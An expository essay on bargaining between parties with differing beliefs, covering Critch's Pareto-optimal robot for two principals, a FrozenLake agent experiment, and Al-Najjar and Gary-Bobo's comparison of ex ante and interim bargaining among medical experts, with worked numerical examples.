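| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
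| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

A wide range of starting weights leads to the same policy, because the robot changes its action only when a weight crosses 1/3 or 2/3. A shift in the weights may not affect the action at all. If half a cake were worth 28 instead of 20, a robot with equal starting weights would split the cake whichever reading it got. A red reading would still move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, but an even split would then be worth 28, and giving Alice the whole cake would be worth only 27.

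The weights matter more over a longer period. Suppose that a new cake arrives every day and that each owner's utilities for the cakes add up. Every day, Alice assigns red a probability of 0.9, whatever happened before, and Bob does the same for green. They start with equal weights.

| Day | Sensor | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 0.90 | 0.10 | All to Alice |
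| 2 | Green | 0.50 | 0.50 | Half each |
| 3 | Green | 0.10 | 0.90 | All to Bob |
| 4 | Red | 0.50 | 0.50 | Half each |
| 5 | Red | 0.90 | 0.10 | All to Alice |
| 6 | Red | 0.99 | 0.01 | All to Alice |
| 7 | Green | 0.90 | 0.10 | All to Alice |

Each red reading multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9, and each green reading divides it by 9. A green reading on day 1 would have given Bob the cake, but on day 7 Alice gets it despite a green reading, because there have been four red readings and three green ones.

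Both owners prefer this arrangement to a fresh bet every morning. Each would expect 27 from a fresh bet on day 2. Alice gives two red readings a probability of 0.81 and one of each colour a probability of 0.18, so with cumulative weights she expects 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9 from the second cake and about 29.2 from the third. Bob expects the same amounts for himself. Each is almost certain of ending up with nearly all the cake, so at least one of them must be wrong. The robot in this model has no forecast of its own, but one that knew the sensor's true frequencies could often predict which owner would lose.

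### Bets, contracts and moral discoveries

Critch describes the robot as a device for settling bets. If Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will arrive tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't, each expects to gain from a deal that favours Alice's values if the Horsemen come and Bob's if they don't. An efficient policy settles bets like this at every step, until there are no others that the robot could settle and both owners would accept.

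The subject of the bet need not matter to anybody. Critch and Russell compare it to a 100-dollar bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year matters to the person holding the stakes only because of the bet. Likewise, the colour of the cake would not matter to a robot that served only Alice or only Bob. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts between parties with different beliefs tend to contain hidden bets of this kind, and that making the bets explicit might help drafters write contracts that are more attractive to both sides.

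Critch also offers a stranger interpretation, in which the hidden coin stands for a fact about which values are right. Either the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the correct goal, or it works as Bob believes and his is. The robot seems to learn what it ought to want by looking at the world. Critch admits that philosophers usually consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" like this, and that the coin is a fiction for the proof. But he suggests that a person who implicitly balances several outlooks this way might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question. He gives no evidence that people work like this, and the theorem doesn't depend on whether they do.

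### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) turned the recursion into a working program. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect rewards. They tested their agent in FrozenLake, a standard simulation in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid and earns a reward for reaching a goal.

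The grid has a separate goal for each of two principals. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent always knows its position, so only the invented coin is hidden from it.

The agent needs an action for every square and every possible division of weight between the principals. Desai and colleagues calculated these actions in advance with point-based value iteration, which calculates the value of acting well at a sample of beliefs and uses those results to approximate the value at other beliefs. Their sample had 331 points.

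In the first run, moves always succeeded, as the first principal believed. The agent initially headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves, at the ninth frame, it turned and went to goal 1. The first principal assigned eight successes a probability of 1, and the second assigned them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so by then the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's.

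In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had given a slip zero probability, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because any multiple of zero is zero. Being certain is therefore much riskier for a principal than being almost certain. If the first principal had thought that one move in a hundred fails, the same slip would have cut their relative weight by a factor of about 20, and a long run of successful moves could have restored it.

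Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing principal would notice the loss, since a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may stop cooperating. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as the loser believed, and averaged the reward the agent earned for that principal. In the first run, the second principal kept expecting the agent to reach goal 2 until the ninth frame, when that expectation fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal lost hope after one move.

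These runs confirm that the program follows the theorem, but they are weak evidence about larger problems or how people would react. In the 2018 reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, one reviewer asked for more experiments and a more significant application, and another pointed out that the test problem has very few states. The second reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its policy from models it receives in advance and doesn't learn from rewards.

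### Should good forecasters get more of what they want?

The agent gives more weight to both the beliefs and the wishes of people who predict well. The extra weight on their wishes is harder to accept. Alice gets the cake because the sensor showed red, although her forecast gives her no better claim to it than Bob has. Only predictions about what the agent observes count, so a principal could be right about everything else and still lose influence through a mistake about a sensor.

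Critch replies that the owners have to accept this if they want an outcome that is efficient by their own beliefs. If they refuse, each will settle for 20 when each could have expected 27. The theorem doesn't show that they should want this kind of efficiency. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that he doesn't take the result as a recommendation and that it can lead to bad outcomes.

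Critch cares about efficiency because it makes cooperation more likely. Negotiators walk away when a plan offers them less than their best alternative, and nobody can be sure what the other side's best alternative is. A plan therefore risks failure needlessly if it could give one side more without giving the other less. But efficient plans also exploit people's mistakes. Critch imagines agreeing to record a podcast because he wrongly trusts the recording software to protect his privacy. His mistake makes him willing to cooperate but leaves him worse off. If an agent runs for years, a principal with inaccurate beliefs loses a small bet at every step, and his or her weight keeps shrinking. Critch calls this a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and he has no formula for balancing the two.

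Filan pointed out that institutions such as the stock market already reward people for knowing more, and that they seem stable. Critch answered that the stock market has provoked revolts too, such as the Occupy Wall Street protests. He worries about a world in which a small minority predicts so well that it accumulates most of the resources. His worst case for the theorem is that someone simply applies the formula, and people agree to an arrangement that looks excellent to each of them but badly harms those whose beliefs turn out to be wrong.

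One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that people would insist on efficiency, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The experiments on bargaining over money support this. But the cake deal favours neither Alice nor Bob when they agree to it, because each expects 27. It becomes unequal only after the sensor reading, when one of them gets everything. People who care about equal prospects can therefore accept shifting weights if the starting weights are right, but anyone who wants equal results has a reason to reject any shift.

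### Choosing the starting weights

The recursion does not determine the starting weights. A robot that gives Alice a weight of 1 and ignores Bob is efficient, but Critch notes that two nations would hardly agree to such a policy. He lists what a full theory of negotiation still needs, in what he takes to be order of difficulty, starting with the disagreement point.

Suppose that Alice could get 28 elsewhere and Bob could get 18. With equal starting weights, the robot chooses a policy worth 27 to each of them, so Alice refuses the deal. The policy that gives her the whole cake on red and half on green is worth 29 to her but only 18 to Bob, who gains nothing from the deal. The Nash solution lies between these two policies, at 28.5 for Alice and 20.25 for Bob. The robot can reach it by giving Alice the whole cake on red and, on green, splitting the cake with probability 3/4 and giving it all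 to Bob with probability 1/4.

In this case, the matching starting weight for Alice is 9/11. As in any Nash solution, the weights are inversely proportional to the gains, which are 0.5 for her and 2.25 for Bob. But with this weight, the robot is indifferent after a green reading between splitting the cake and giving it to Bob. Any lottery between the two satisfies the recursion, including those that leave Alice or Bob with less than they could get elsewhere. The owners therefore have to specify the lottery as well as the weights.

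This is the second item on Critch's list. He suggests adjusting the principals' utilities very slightly so that the edge of the feasible set becomes curved and each pair of weights determines a single point. He leaves the details to later work.

### Reporting beliefs honestly

The robot also needs to know what its owners believe. One NeurIPS reviewer thought relying on this was impractical, because people may be unwilling to state their beliefs or unable to state them precisely enough. Another reviewer found the mechanism reassuring, because an owner whose model fits the observations well gains weight in the robot's decisions and so seems to have no reason to cheat.

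That reassurance goes too far, because Bob can gain by misreporting his belief. Suppose he agrees with Alice that red has a probability of 0.9, and they start with equal weights. If Bob is honest, the weights never move and the robot splits the cake, which is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose he reports 0.7 instead. A red reading then makes the weights proportional to 0.9 and 0.7, which raises Alice's share of the weight to about 0.56, not enough to change the split. A green reading makes them proportional to 0.1 and 0.3, which lowers her share to 0.25, and the robot gives Bob the whole cake, worth 30 to him. By his true belief, Bob now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, while Alice's expectation falls to 18.

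Critch had listed this among the unsolved problems and mentioned that owners could also cheat by exaggerating their alternatives. In the original case, where disagreement is worth nothing to either owner, Alice could claim she would get 26 elsewhere. If Bob believes her, the Nash solution moves from 27 each to 29 for her and 18 for him. Critch expects the literature on mechanisms that reward honesty to be a good place to start, but he offers no solution.

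He also thinks a machine will have to learn its owners' utilities and beliefs, because people find it so hard to write down their goals. For utilities, he points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what that person does. Any such method would have to avoid giving people a new reason to mislead the machine.

The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from one another. Otherwise Alice might trade some of her weight for Bob's information. Critch told Filan that people rarely have full common knowledge of a disagreement, since two people who argue about whether a policy will cause distress may not mean the same thing by "distress". If he is right, few real groups satisfy the theorem's assumption.

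The model also assumes a sharp boundary between the robot and its surroundings, which Critch considers unsuitable for a machine that others could copy or simulate. It treats the principals as perfect Bayesians, who change their minds only when they observe something new. Real people can also change their minds by thinking for longer, which the recursion has no rule for.

### Keeping the loser to the deal

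The robot itself has no reason to abandon the plan, because after every observation the best action under its current weights is the one the original plan prescribed. Gail and Hugo's foundation, by contrast, wanted to change its plan as soon as the coin had landed.

Once the sensor has shown red, Bob expects nothing from the robot and would like to renegotiate. If he can, and if disagreement is still worth nothing to either owner, the Nash solution is now an even split, because the colour is known and there is nothing left to bet on. After a green reading, Alice would want to renegotiate, with the same result. If the owners foresee this, each can expect only 20 from the robot, so they gain nothing from betting. Critch and Russell say that explicit bets could make negotiations more successful only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets have been settled. They left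 the case of owners who keep some control over the robot to future work.

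## Medical experts who bargain before or after seeing the data

If the cake's owners renegotiate after the sensor reading, they lose only a bet on a colour that neither cares about. Waiting can do more harm when the evidence bears on the decision itself. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021) studied experts who want the same result, such as a patient's recovery, but disagree about which treatment will achieve it. They showed that experts who bargain after seeing the data can end up with worse results, whatever the truth is, than if they had bargained beforehand. The revised version, published under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2023), has the same main findings.

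The experts are the principals in this model. They share one utility function, know one another's priors, and all see the same data. The states are rival theories about what the treatments do. The experts agree on how probable any set of data would be under each theory. This assumption doesn't restrict the model, because if two experts draw different predictions from one theory, we can count it as two theories.

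Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo argue that even plentiful data may not end such disagreements, because the data often come only from the policy already in force and reveal little about the alternatives. They cite research on whether capital punishment deters murder, in which estimates range from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lives lost, depending only on which plausible assumptions the researcher makes.

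### Two doctors and three test results

Iris and Joel are doctors who must choose between the existing treatment and two new ones, A and B. One of the new treatments is right for the disease and the other is wrong. The right one gains 1 compared with the existing treatment, and the wrong one loses 2. Iris is 80 per cent sure that A is right, and Joel is 80 per cent sure that B is. If they can't agree, they keep the existing treatment.

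Without further evidence, Iris and Joel cannot agree on a change from the status quo. Treatment A is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to Iris but 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 to Joel, while B is worth −1.4 to Iris and 0.4 to Joel. A coin toss between A and B is worth −0.5 to both. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call cases like this "hard choices", because each expert sees a way to improve on the status quo but the other would veto it.

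The doctors can now run three independent tests, each pointing to the right treatment with probability 0.7. All three point to A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 if A is right and 0.3³ = 0.027 if B is right. Exactly two point to A with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 if A is right and 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189 if B is right.

| Tests favouring A | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Likelihood ratio for A | Binding rule | Interim bargaining |
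|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.027 | 12.7 | A | A |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 2.33 | A | Existing treatment |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.441 | 0.43 | B | Existing treatment |
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 0.08 | B | B |

Suppose the doctors bargain before seeing the test results, over a binding rule for responding to them. For each state, the two doctors' probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their expected gains equals the rule's gain if A is right plus its gain if B is right. Using A after three results in its favour adds 0.343 − 2 × 0.027 = 0.289 to this sum. Using A after two adds 0.441 − 2 × 0.189 = 0.063. Both amounts are positive because both likelihood ratios exceed 2, the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. The same holds for B, so following the majority of the tests maximises the sum. This rule also gives both doctors the same expected gain, so it maximises the product of their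 expected gains too.

The majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The rule therefore earns 0.784 − 2 × 0.216 = 0.352 if A is right, and by symmetry the same if B is right.

If the doctors instead wait for the results and then bargain with their updated beliefs, Joel will accept A only if his odds on it exceed 2:1. His odds start at 1:4, so he needs a likelihood ratio above 8. Three results for A give a ratio of 12.7, which raises his probability for A to 0.76 and makes A worth 0.28 to him. Two results for A give only 2.33. His probability for A is then 0.37, so A is worth −0.89 to him, and he vetoes it. B is now worth −0.11 to him, so he no longer wants it either. The doctors therefore keep the existing treatment, although Iris expects 0.71 from A.

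Interim bargaining therefore changes the treatment only when the tests are unanimous. It yields 0.343 − 2 × 0.027 = 0.289 in either state. This is 0.063, or about 18 per cent, less than the binding rule yields, because the doctors ignore two-to-one results.

The interim rule is inadmissible because the binding rule does better in both states. Iris, Joel and anyone else with these utilities would prefer the binding rule in advance, whatever probability they gave to A. Under the interim rule, even careful and honest doctors lose this advantage, because Joel expects A to do harm after a two-to-one result.

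Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo describe the binding rule as a speculative bet in which each expert bets on the data that would support his or her theory. Before the tests, each doctor puts the probability that most results will support his or her favourite at 0.8 × 0.784 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.67. Unlike the bet on the cake, this one would also appeal to two people who shared a belief.

### From caution to paralysis

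Under interim bargaining, more confident doctors need more evidence before they will agree. If each puts probability *p* on a different treatment, they adopt a new treatment only when the likelihood ratio is above 2 × p/(1 − p). The binding rule requires a ratio above 2 however confident they are, because their opposing beliefs offset each other. Each extra test in favour of a treatment multiplies its likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so we can convert these thresholds into the number of tests by which a treatment must lead its rival.

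| Procedure | Required likelihood ratio | Required lead in tests | Gain with 3 tests | Gain with 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | 2 | 1 | 0.352 | 0.765 |
| Interim, doctors 80% sure | 8 | 3 | 0.289 | 0.746 |
| Interim, doctors 90% sure | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0.561 |
| Interim, doctors 99% sure | 198 | 7 | 0 | 0.312 |
| Interim, doctors certain | Infinite | None is enough | 0 | 0 |

Doctors who are 90 per cent sure will not act even on three unanimous results. Those who are certain keep the existing treatment whatever the evidence, which Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call "complete paralysis". Ex ante bargaining still works for them, because each expects the tests to support his or her own theory. Iris expects 0.352 from the majority rule if she is sure that A is right, and Joel expects the same if he is sure that A is wrong.

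As the number of tests grows, the gain from the binding rule approaches 1, the most that anyone could get by knowing the truth. The gain from interim bargaining also approaches 1 unless the doctors are certain, because the data eventually bring their beliefs together. With 11 tests, doctors who are 80 per cent sure lose only about 0.02 by waiting to bargain until they have seen the data. The loss is serious when the evidence is strong enough to guide a neutral person but too weak to persuade the more doubtful expert.

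### The Nash planner

To find out how general the problem is, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo describe the bargain as the choice of an imaginary "Nash planner", who has a single belief and maximises expected utility. The planner's belief is a weighted average of the experts' beliefs, and the bargain determines the weights.

Let δ(θ) be a treatment's gain over the status quo in state θ, and let Eᵢ(δ) be expert *i*'s expected gain under their own probabilities pᵢ(θ).

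Maximising the product of these expected gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Now start from the Nash solution δ* and raise the gain in one state θ by a tiny amount ε. Expert *i*'s expected gain rises by pᵢ(θ)ε, and its logarithm rises by pᵢ(θ)ε/Eᵢ(δ*). Adding this up over all *n* experts shows that an extra unit of gain in state θ counts in proportion to

π*(θ) = m₁p₁(θ) + … + mₙpₙ(θ), where mᵢ = c/Eᵢ(δ*)

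and the constant *c* makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose some other feasible treatment had a higher expected gain than δ* under the belief π*. The experts could then replace δ* with a lottery that gave this treatment a very small chance and otherwise gave δ*, and the product would rise. But δ* has the largest product, so no such treatment exists, and δ* maximises expected utility under π*. The proof requires that the experts share a utility function, that they can use lotteries, and that each expects a positive gain from the solution. It works for any number of experts and states, and for both ex ante and interim bargaining.

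The example of the statisticians Eva and Finn provides a check. When they gave hypothesis H probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the Nash solution was a lottery worth 0.75 to Eva and 0.375 to Finn. Finn expects half as much as Eva, so he gets twice her weight. The planner's probability for H is therefore ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.5. The planner is then indifferent between H and its rival, so this belief, like the robot's starting weights, doesn't determine the lottery.

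Experts who are pessimistic about the chosen option get more weight because the Nash product responds to proportional changes in expected gains. Adding 0.01 to each expert's expected gain raises Eva's by 1.3 per cent and Finn's by 2.7 per cent. If an expert expects almost nothing from a treatment, the planner's belief is almost the same as that expert's. After three test results for A, for example, A is worth 0.94 to Iris and 0.28 to Joel, so Joel has 77 per cent of the weight. The weight depends on pessimism about the particular treatment rather than general pessimism, so Iris would have been the pessimist if the tests had favoured B.

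Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call the planner's belief a "compromise belief". They compare it with Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of several models by giving each a weight. Statisticians usually base these weights on factors such as fit and complexity. The compromise belief also depends on what is at stake, which treatments are feasible and what happens if the experts don't agree. This suits a committee that may approve a new drug only if it improves on the existing one, but it makes the compromise belief a poor summary of the evidence. If the existing treatment became less effective, the planner's belief about A could change even though nobody had learned anything about A.

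A bargained lottery is more stable than one person's indifference between two options, which ends with the slightest change of opinion. If Finn's belief changes slightly, the odds of the lottery change slightly, but he and Eva still use a lottery. Instead of using a lottery, medical experts could give one treatment to a fixed share of patients and the other to the rest.

### Why bargaining and updating do not commute

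An ex ante planner has one belief before the data arrive and updates it by Bayes' rule. As with the robot's owners, updating multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to the data. Interim bargaining produces a new planner for each set of data, with weights that depend on what the experts expect to gain after seeing the data, not on how well they predicted it.

To compare the two, suppose Iris and Joel can combine elements of both treatments. They can choose any gains *a* if A is right and *b* if B is right, provided a² + b² is at most 1. They have the same priors as before and run a single test that is correct with probability 0.7. Before the test, Iris expects a result for A with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and Joel expects one with probability 0.38.

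| | Iris's weight | Joel's weight | Planner's belief in A | Gain if A is right | Gain if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Binding rule, after a result for A | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Interim bargaining, after a result for A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Iris gains weight under the binding rule because she predicted the result better, but she loses weight under interim bargaining because she is now happier than Joel with the likely treatment. Both planners become more confident in A, but the interim planner moves only about half as far and chooses a treatment that hedges more.

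If A is right, the test favours A 70 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time the doctors choose the mirror-image treatment for B. The binding rule gives an average of 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.39, or about 0.762, compared with about 0.751 for interim bargaining. The figures are the same if B is right, so interim bargaining is again worse in both states.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove two general results about such cases. Both assume that:

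- at least two experts have different priors,
- the data are informative, so that some result is more likely in one state than in the other,
- there are exactly two states, and
- the set of feasible gains is strictly convex with a smooth boundary, like the disc in this example.

The inertia result is that when the likelihood ratio in favor of a state exceeds some cutoff, the treatment chosen under the binding rule does better in that state than the one chosen by interim bargaining. In the example the cutoff is 1, so after a result for A, the gain if A is right is 0.92 under the binding rule and 0.84 under interim bargaining. The interim choice does better if B is right, so inertia alone doesn't show that waiting to bargain is a mistake.

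Under the same assumptions, interim bargaining is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule does at least as well in both states and better in at least one. The proof uses the complete class theorem from statistics, according to which every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior. A person with a fixed prior must multiply the odds on A by the likelihood ratio, which is 7/3 for a result for A and 3/7 for a result for B. That person's odds after the two results must therefore differ by a factor of (7/3)² = 5.44. The interim planner's odds are about 1.54 after a result for A and 0.65 after a result for B, a factor of only 2.4. No prior could produce both, and the smooth boundary ensures that no other belief would lead to the same choices, so the interim rule does not maximise expected utility for any prior.

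If the experts had the same prior, the weights would make no difference, and the interim planner would be a Bayesian with that prior. Myerson (1981) had already proved, in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition about whether welfare is assessed before or after uncertainty resolves. The Nash solution is not utilitarian, because its weights depend on the options.

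The propositions don't quantify the experts' loss. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo write that it can be severe, and it was 18 per cent with three tests and a choice between fixed treatments. When the doctors can combine treatments, the loss is only about 1.4 per cent. Every test result then still affects the decision reached in interim bargaining, though too weakly. With fixed treatments, a veto prevents some results from affecting it.

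### More than two states

With two states, the likelihood ratio ranks all possible data from the strongest evidence for one state to the strongest evidence for the other, but with more states there is no such ranking. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that their results extend to some of these cases. They prove only that, for two experts and any number of states, interim bargaining is ex ante inefficient if the experts disagree enough about what the data will show.

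The number ρ measures this disagreement. Each possible result has a ratio of Iris's probability to Joel's, and the largest ratio divided by the smallest is 1 + ρ. For the single test, this is (0.62/0.38) / (0.38/0.62) = 2.66, so ρ is 1.66. By the theorem, interim bargaining is inefficient when ρ exceeds some threshold ρ*. The theorem requires a strictly convex feasible set with a smooth frontier. It also requires that, after every result, the experts still disagree and there is room for improvement, and that each expert expects a positive gain from every admissible treatment both would accept.

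The threshold is zero if one expert has less than half the planner's weight after one result and more than half after another. The single test meets this condition, since Iris has a weight of 0.45 after a result for A and 0.55 after a result for B. If one expert has at least half the weight after every result, the threshold may be higher. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider the condition weak when there are many possible results, because each of two experts with different theories will then usually find some results far more surprising than the other does.

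The proof constructs a trade in which the doctors agree to replace the interim choice with the binding rule's choice after either result. This raises Iris's expected gain by 0.058 and lowers Joel's by 0.065 after a result for A, and raises Joel's by 0.058 and lowers Iris's by 0.065 after a result for B. Joel loses more when the result favours A than he gains when it favours B, but he thinks a result for B is more likely. Before seeing the result, he therefore expects to gain 0.62 × 0.058 − 0.38 × 0.065, or about 0.011, from the trade, and so does Iris.

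They can make this trade without money. Iris concedes after one result, and in return Joel concedes after the other. A treatment affects both doctors' goals at once, so neither can compensate the other with a private payment.

This theorem doesn't show that interim bargaining is inadmissible. A rule that is Pareto efficient by the experts' priors is always admissible in this model, because a rule that did better in every state would be better for everyone. But an inefficient rule may also be admissible, since there may be no alternative that does at least as well in every state. So with more than two states, the case for the binding rule can depend on beliefs that cannot all be right.

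Interim bargaining can also be efficient. If the data are so strong that the experts almost agree after seeing them, and neither could gain much from his or her favourite treatment, they may have nothing left to trade.

### Smooth sets, corners and different goals

The original choice between A, B and the existing treatment doesn't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, because its feasible set is a triangle, which has corners. Interim bargaining was inadmissible in that example, but at a corner the planner's belief can change without changing the best treatment.

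For example, suppose Iris and Joel replace their three tests with a single one that is correct with probability 0.9. Its likelihood ratio is 9, just above the 8 needed under interim bargaining. After a result for A, Joel gives A a probability of 0.69 and expects a payoff of 0.08 from the matching treatment, so he agrees to it. Under both procedures, the treatment now matches the test result and the expected payoff is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 in either state. The interim planner's belief still differs from the binding planner's, but both choose the same treatments.

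The results also require the experts to have the same utilities. If Iris cared mainly about survival and Joel about side effects, the Nash solution would still exist, but a change in the treatment's effects in one state could be good for Iris and bad for Joel. There would then be no single gain for each state, so the planner's average of beliefs would no longer describe the bargain. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that inertia and inadmissibility would still occur, but say this needs new proofs. They think the assumption suits econometricians who all want accurate predictions but disagree about the model. It suits few disputes between countries or political parties, because these are rarely only about facts.

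Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo also assume that experts who bargain reach the Nash solution. They cite Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, who showed in 1986 that bargainers reach this solution when they take turns making offers and the time between offers becomes very short. The doctors' paralysis depends less on this assumption, because any procedure that gives each of them a veto would block A after a two-to-one result.

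### Keeping the doctors to the rule

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo regard ex ante bargaining as an ideal and consider interim bargaining more realistic in many situations. Ex ante bargaining requires experts to plan for every possible set of data and to resist all attempts to renegotiate once they have seen the data.

The rule is vulnerable if one doctor can withdraw from it alone. After two results for A, the rule prescribes A, and Joel would rather return to the existing treatment. Iris would not, so they will never abandon the rule by mutual consent. The same is true after any result and for any ex ante efficient rule in this model, because if both experts preferred another treatment after some result, they could have improved the rule by including it. A contract that can be changed only with both doctors' consent would therefore be enough. If either doctor can cancel it alone, the existing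 treatment becomes the disagreement point again, and they return to interim bargaining.

This argument applies only when information is public. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which people with private information may unanimously reject a decision rule that was efficient given their incentives. They therefore define "durable" rules, which can withstand proposals to change them. Iris and Joel don't face this problem, because each knows the other's prior and both see the test results.

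The doctors could also appoint an agent to carry out the rule. An agent who starts with a probability of one half for A and updates by Bayes' rule will follow the majority of the tests and never want to depart from the rule. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain that rules chosen in advance by other methods may lack this property. Minimax regret, for example, selects the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best achievable result. Such a rule may be optimal for some prior, but a decision-maker who doesn't hold that prior may see no reason to follow the rule once the data are in. They mention a regulator that publishes its conditions for approving a drug and then rejects one that meets them all. The doctors' agent will be content to follow the rule even though Joel objects to it, because the agent acts on a prior that neither doctor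 holds.

### The parallel with pre-analysis plans

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo cite pre-analysis plans as evidence that people can make such commitments. In these plans, researchers state before seeing their data how they will analyse it. Federal agencies and research journals increasingly enforce them. Olken (2015) explains in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires such plans for the confirmatory trials it uses to approve drugs. Researchers must complete and archive the plan before they compare the treatment groups.

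Pre-analysis plans are only a partial parallel. They mainly stop researchers from searching their data for a result they like, whereas Iris and Joel need a commitment even though neither would misuse the data. A plan for analysing a trial also doesn't commit anyone to a treatment. Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) comes closer to what the doctors need. He treats the rule that turns estimates into a recommendation as part of a study's design, which researchers should choose in advance along with the method of collecting data and the estimator. He points out that the theoretical guarantees then apply to the procedure and not to the particular recommendation. Joel could accept the majority rule on these terms and still think it had chosen the wrong treatment.

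Experience with pre-analysis plans also shows how hard it is to plan for everything. Olken writes that specifying the analysis for every possible outcome can quickly become overwhelming. Even a detailed plan would probably not have covered what happened in a study of scholarships in Kenya, where lightning struck a school, some people in the community linked the strike to the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) argue that a short registration form usually provides the main benefits of a plan, and that a strong norm of writing more detailed plans can hold back learning. They make an exception for studies in which one party has a vested interest.

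Iris and Joel have only four possible results to plan for. With richer data, they could tell their agent which prior to start from and how probable each kind of result is under each theory, and have the agent update by Bayes' rule. To find the right prior, they would still have to work out what each expects to gain from the whole plan. And if something happened that they had assigned no probabilities to, like the lightning strike, the rule would give no answer and they would have to bargain after the event.

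## When a bargain is only a bet: tests of social efficiency

The two owners of the cake both prefer their deal to an even split, and Iris and Joel both prefer their binding rule to bargaining after the tests, so both agreements are improvements by the standard of ex ante Pareto efficiency. But the cake deal only decides who gets a prize, whereas the doctors' rule leads to better treatment. Some economists, mostly worried about speculation in financial markets, have proposed stricter tests that distinguish between such agreements.

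### Trading on the price of oil

In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, two traders, Ann and Bob, have one dollar each. Ann thinks the probability that oil will be above 100 dollars a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bob thinks it is 1/3. Both value money in proportion to the amount. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if oil is above 100 dollars and Bob will get both if it isn't. Each now expects 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 dollars instead of 1.

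Ann and Bob's bet is mathematically the same as a trade in fruit. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they swap, leaving one with both apples and the other with both bananas. Both then enjoy their fruit, whereas either Ann or Bob will lose a dollar. Ann and Bob cannot both be right about oil, and they would have no reason to bet if they agreed about it. Their willingness to bet is a case of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

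Gayer and colleagues compare two buyers who would each pay 100 dollars for a ring, one because it is beautiful and the other because he believes it foretells the future. A seller who doubts the ring's powers exploits a mistake only in the second case. Gayer and colleagues also point out that arguing can change people's forecasts but not their taste for apples.

### A belief that everyone could share

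The oil trade fails the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues for the same reason that Ann and Ben's bet on the weather did. An arrangement *f* no-betting Pareto dominates another, *g*, if every party to the deal strictly prefers *f* under their own belief and there is also a single belief p₀, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer *f*. The parties are the people who care, in at least one state, whether they get *f* or *g*. No such shared belief exists for the oil trade, because Ann would gain only if the probability of a high price were above one half, and Bob only if it were below.

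Gilboa and colleagues proved that a suitable p₀ exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties' utilities, the weighted total is higher under *f* in at least one state. Ann and Bob's trade fails this test because, with equal weights, their total is 2 dollars before and after the trade, whatever happens to oil. A regulator who sees that the parties want to trade therefore needs to know only their utilities, not their beliefs, to apply the test.

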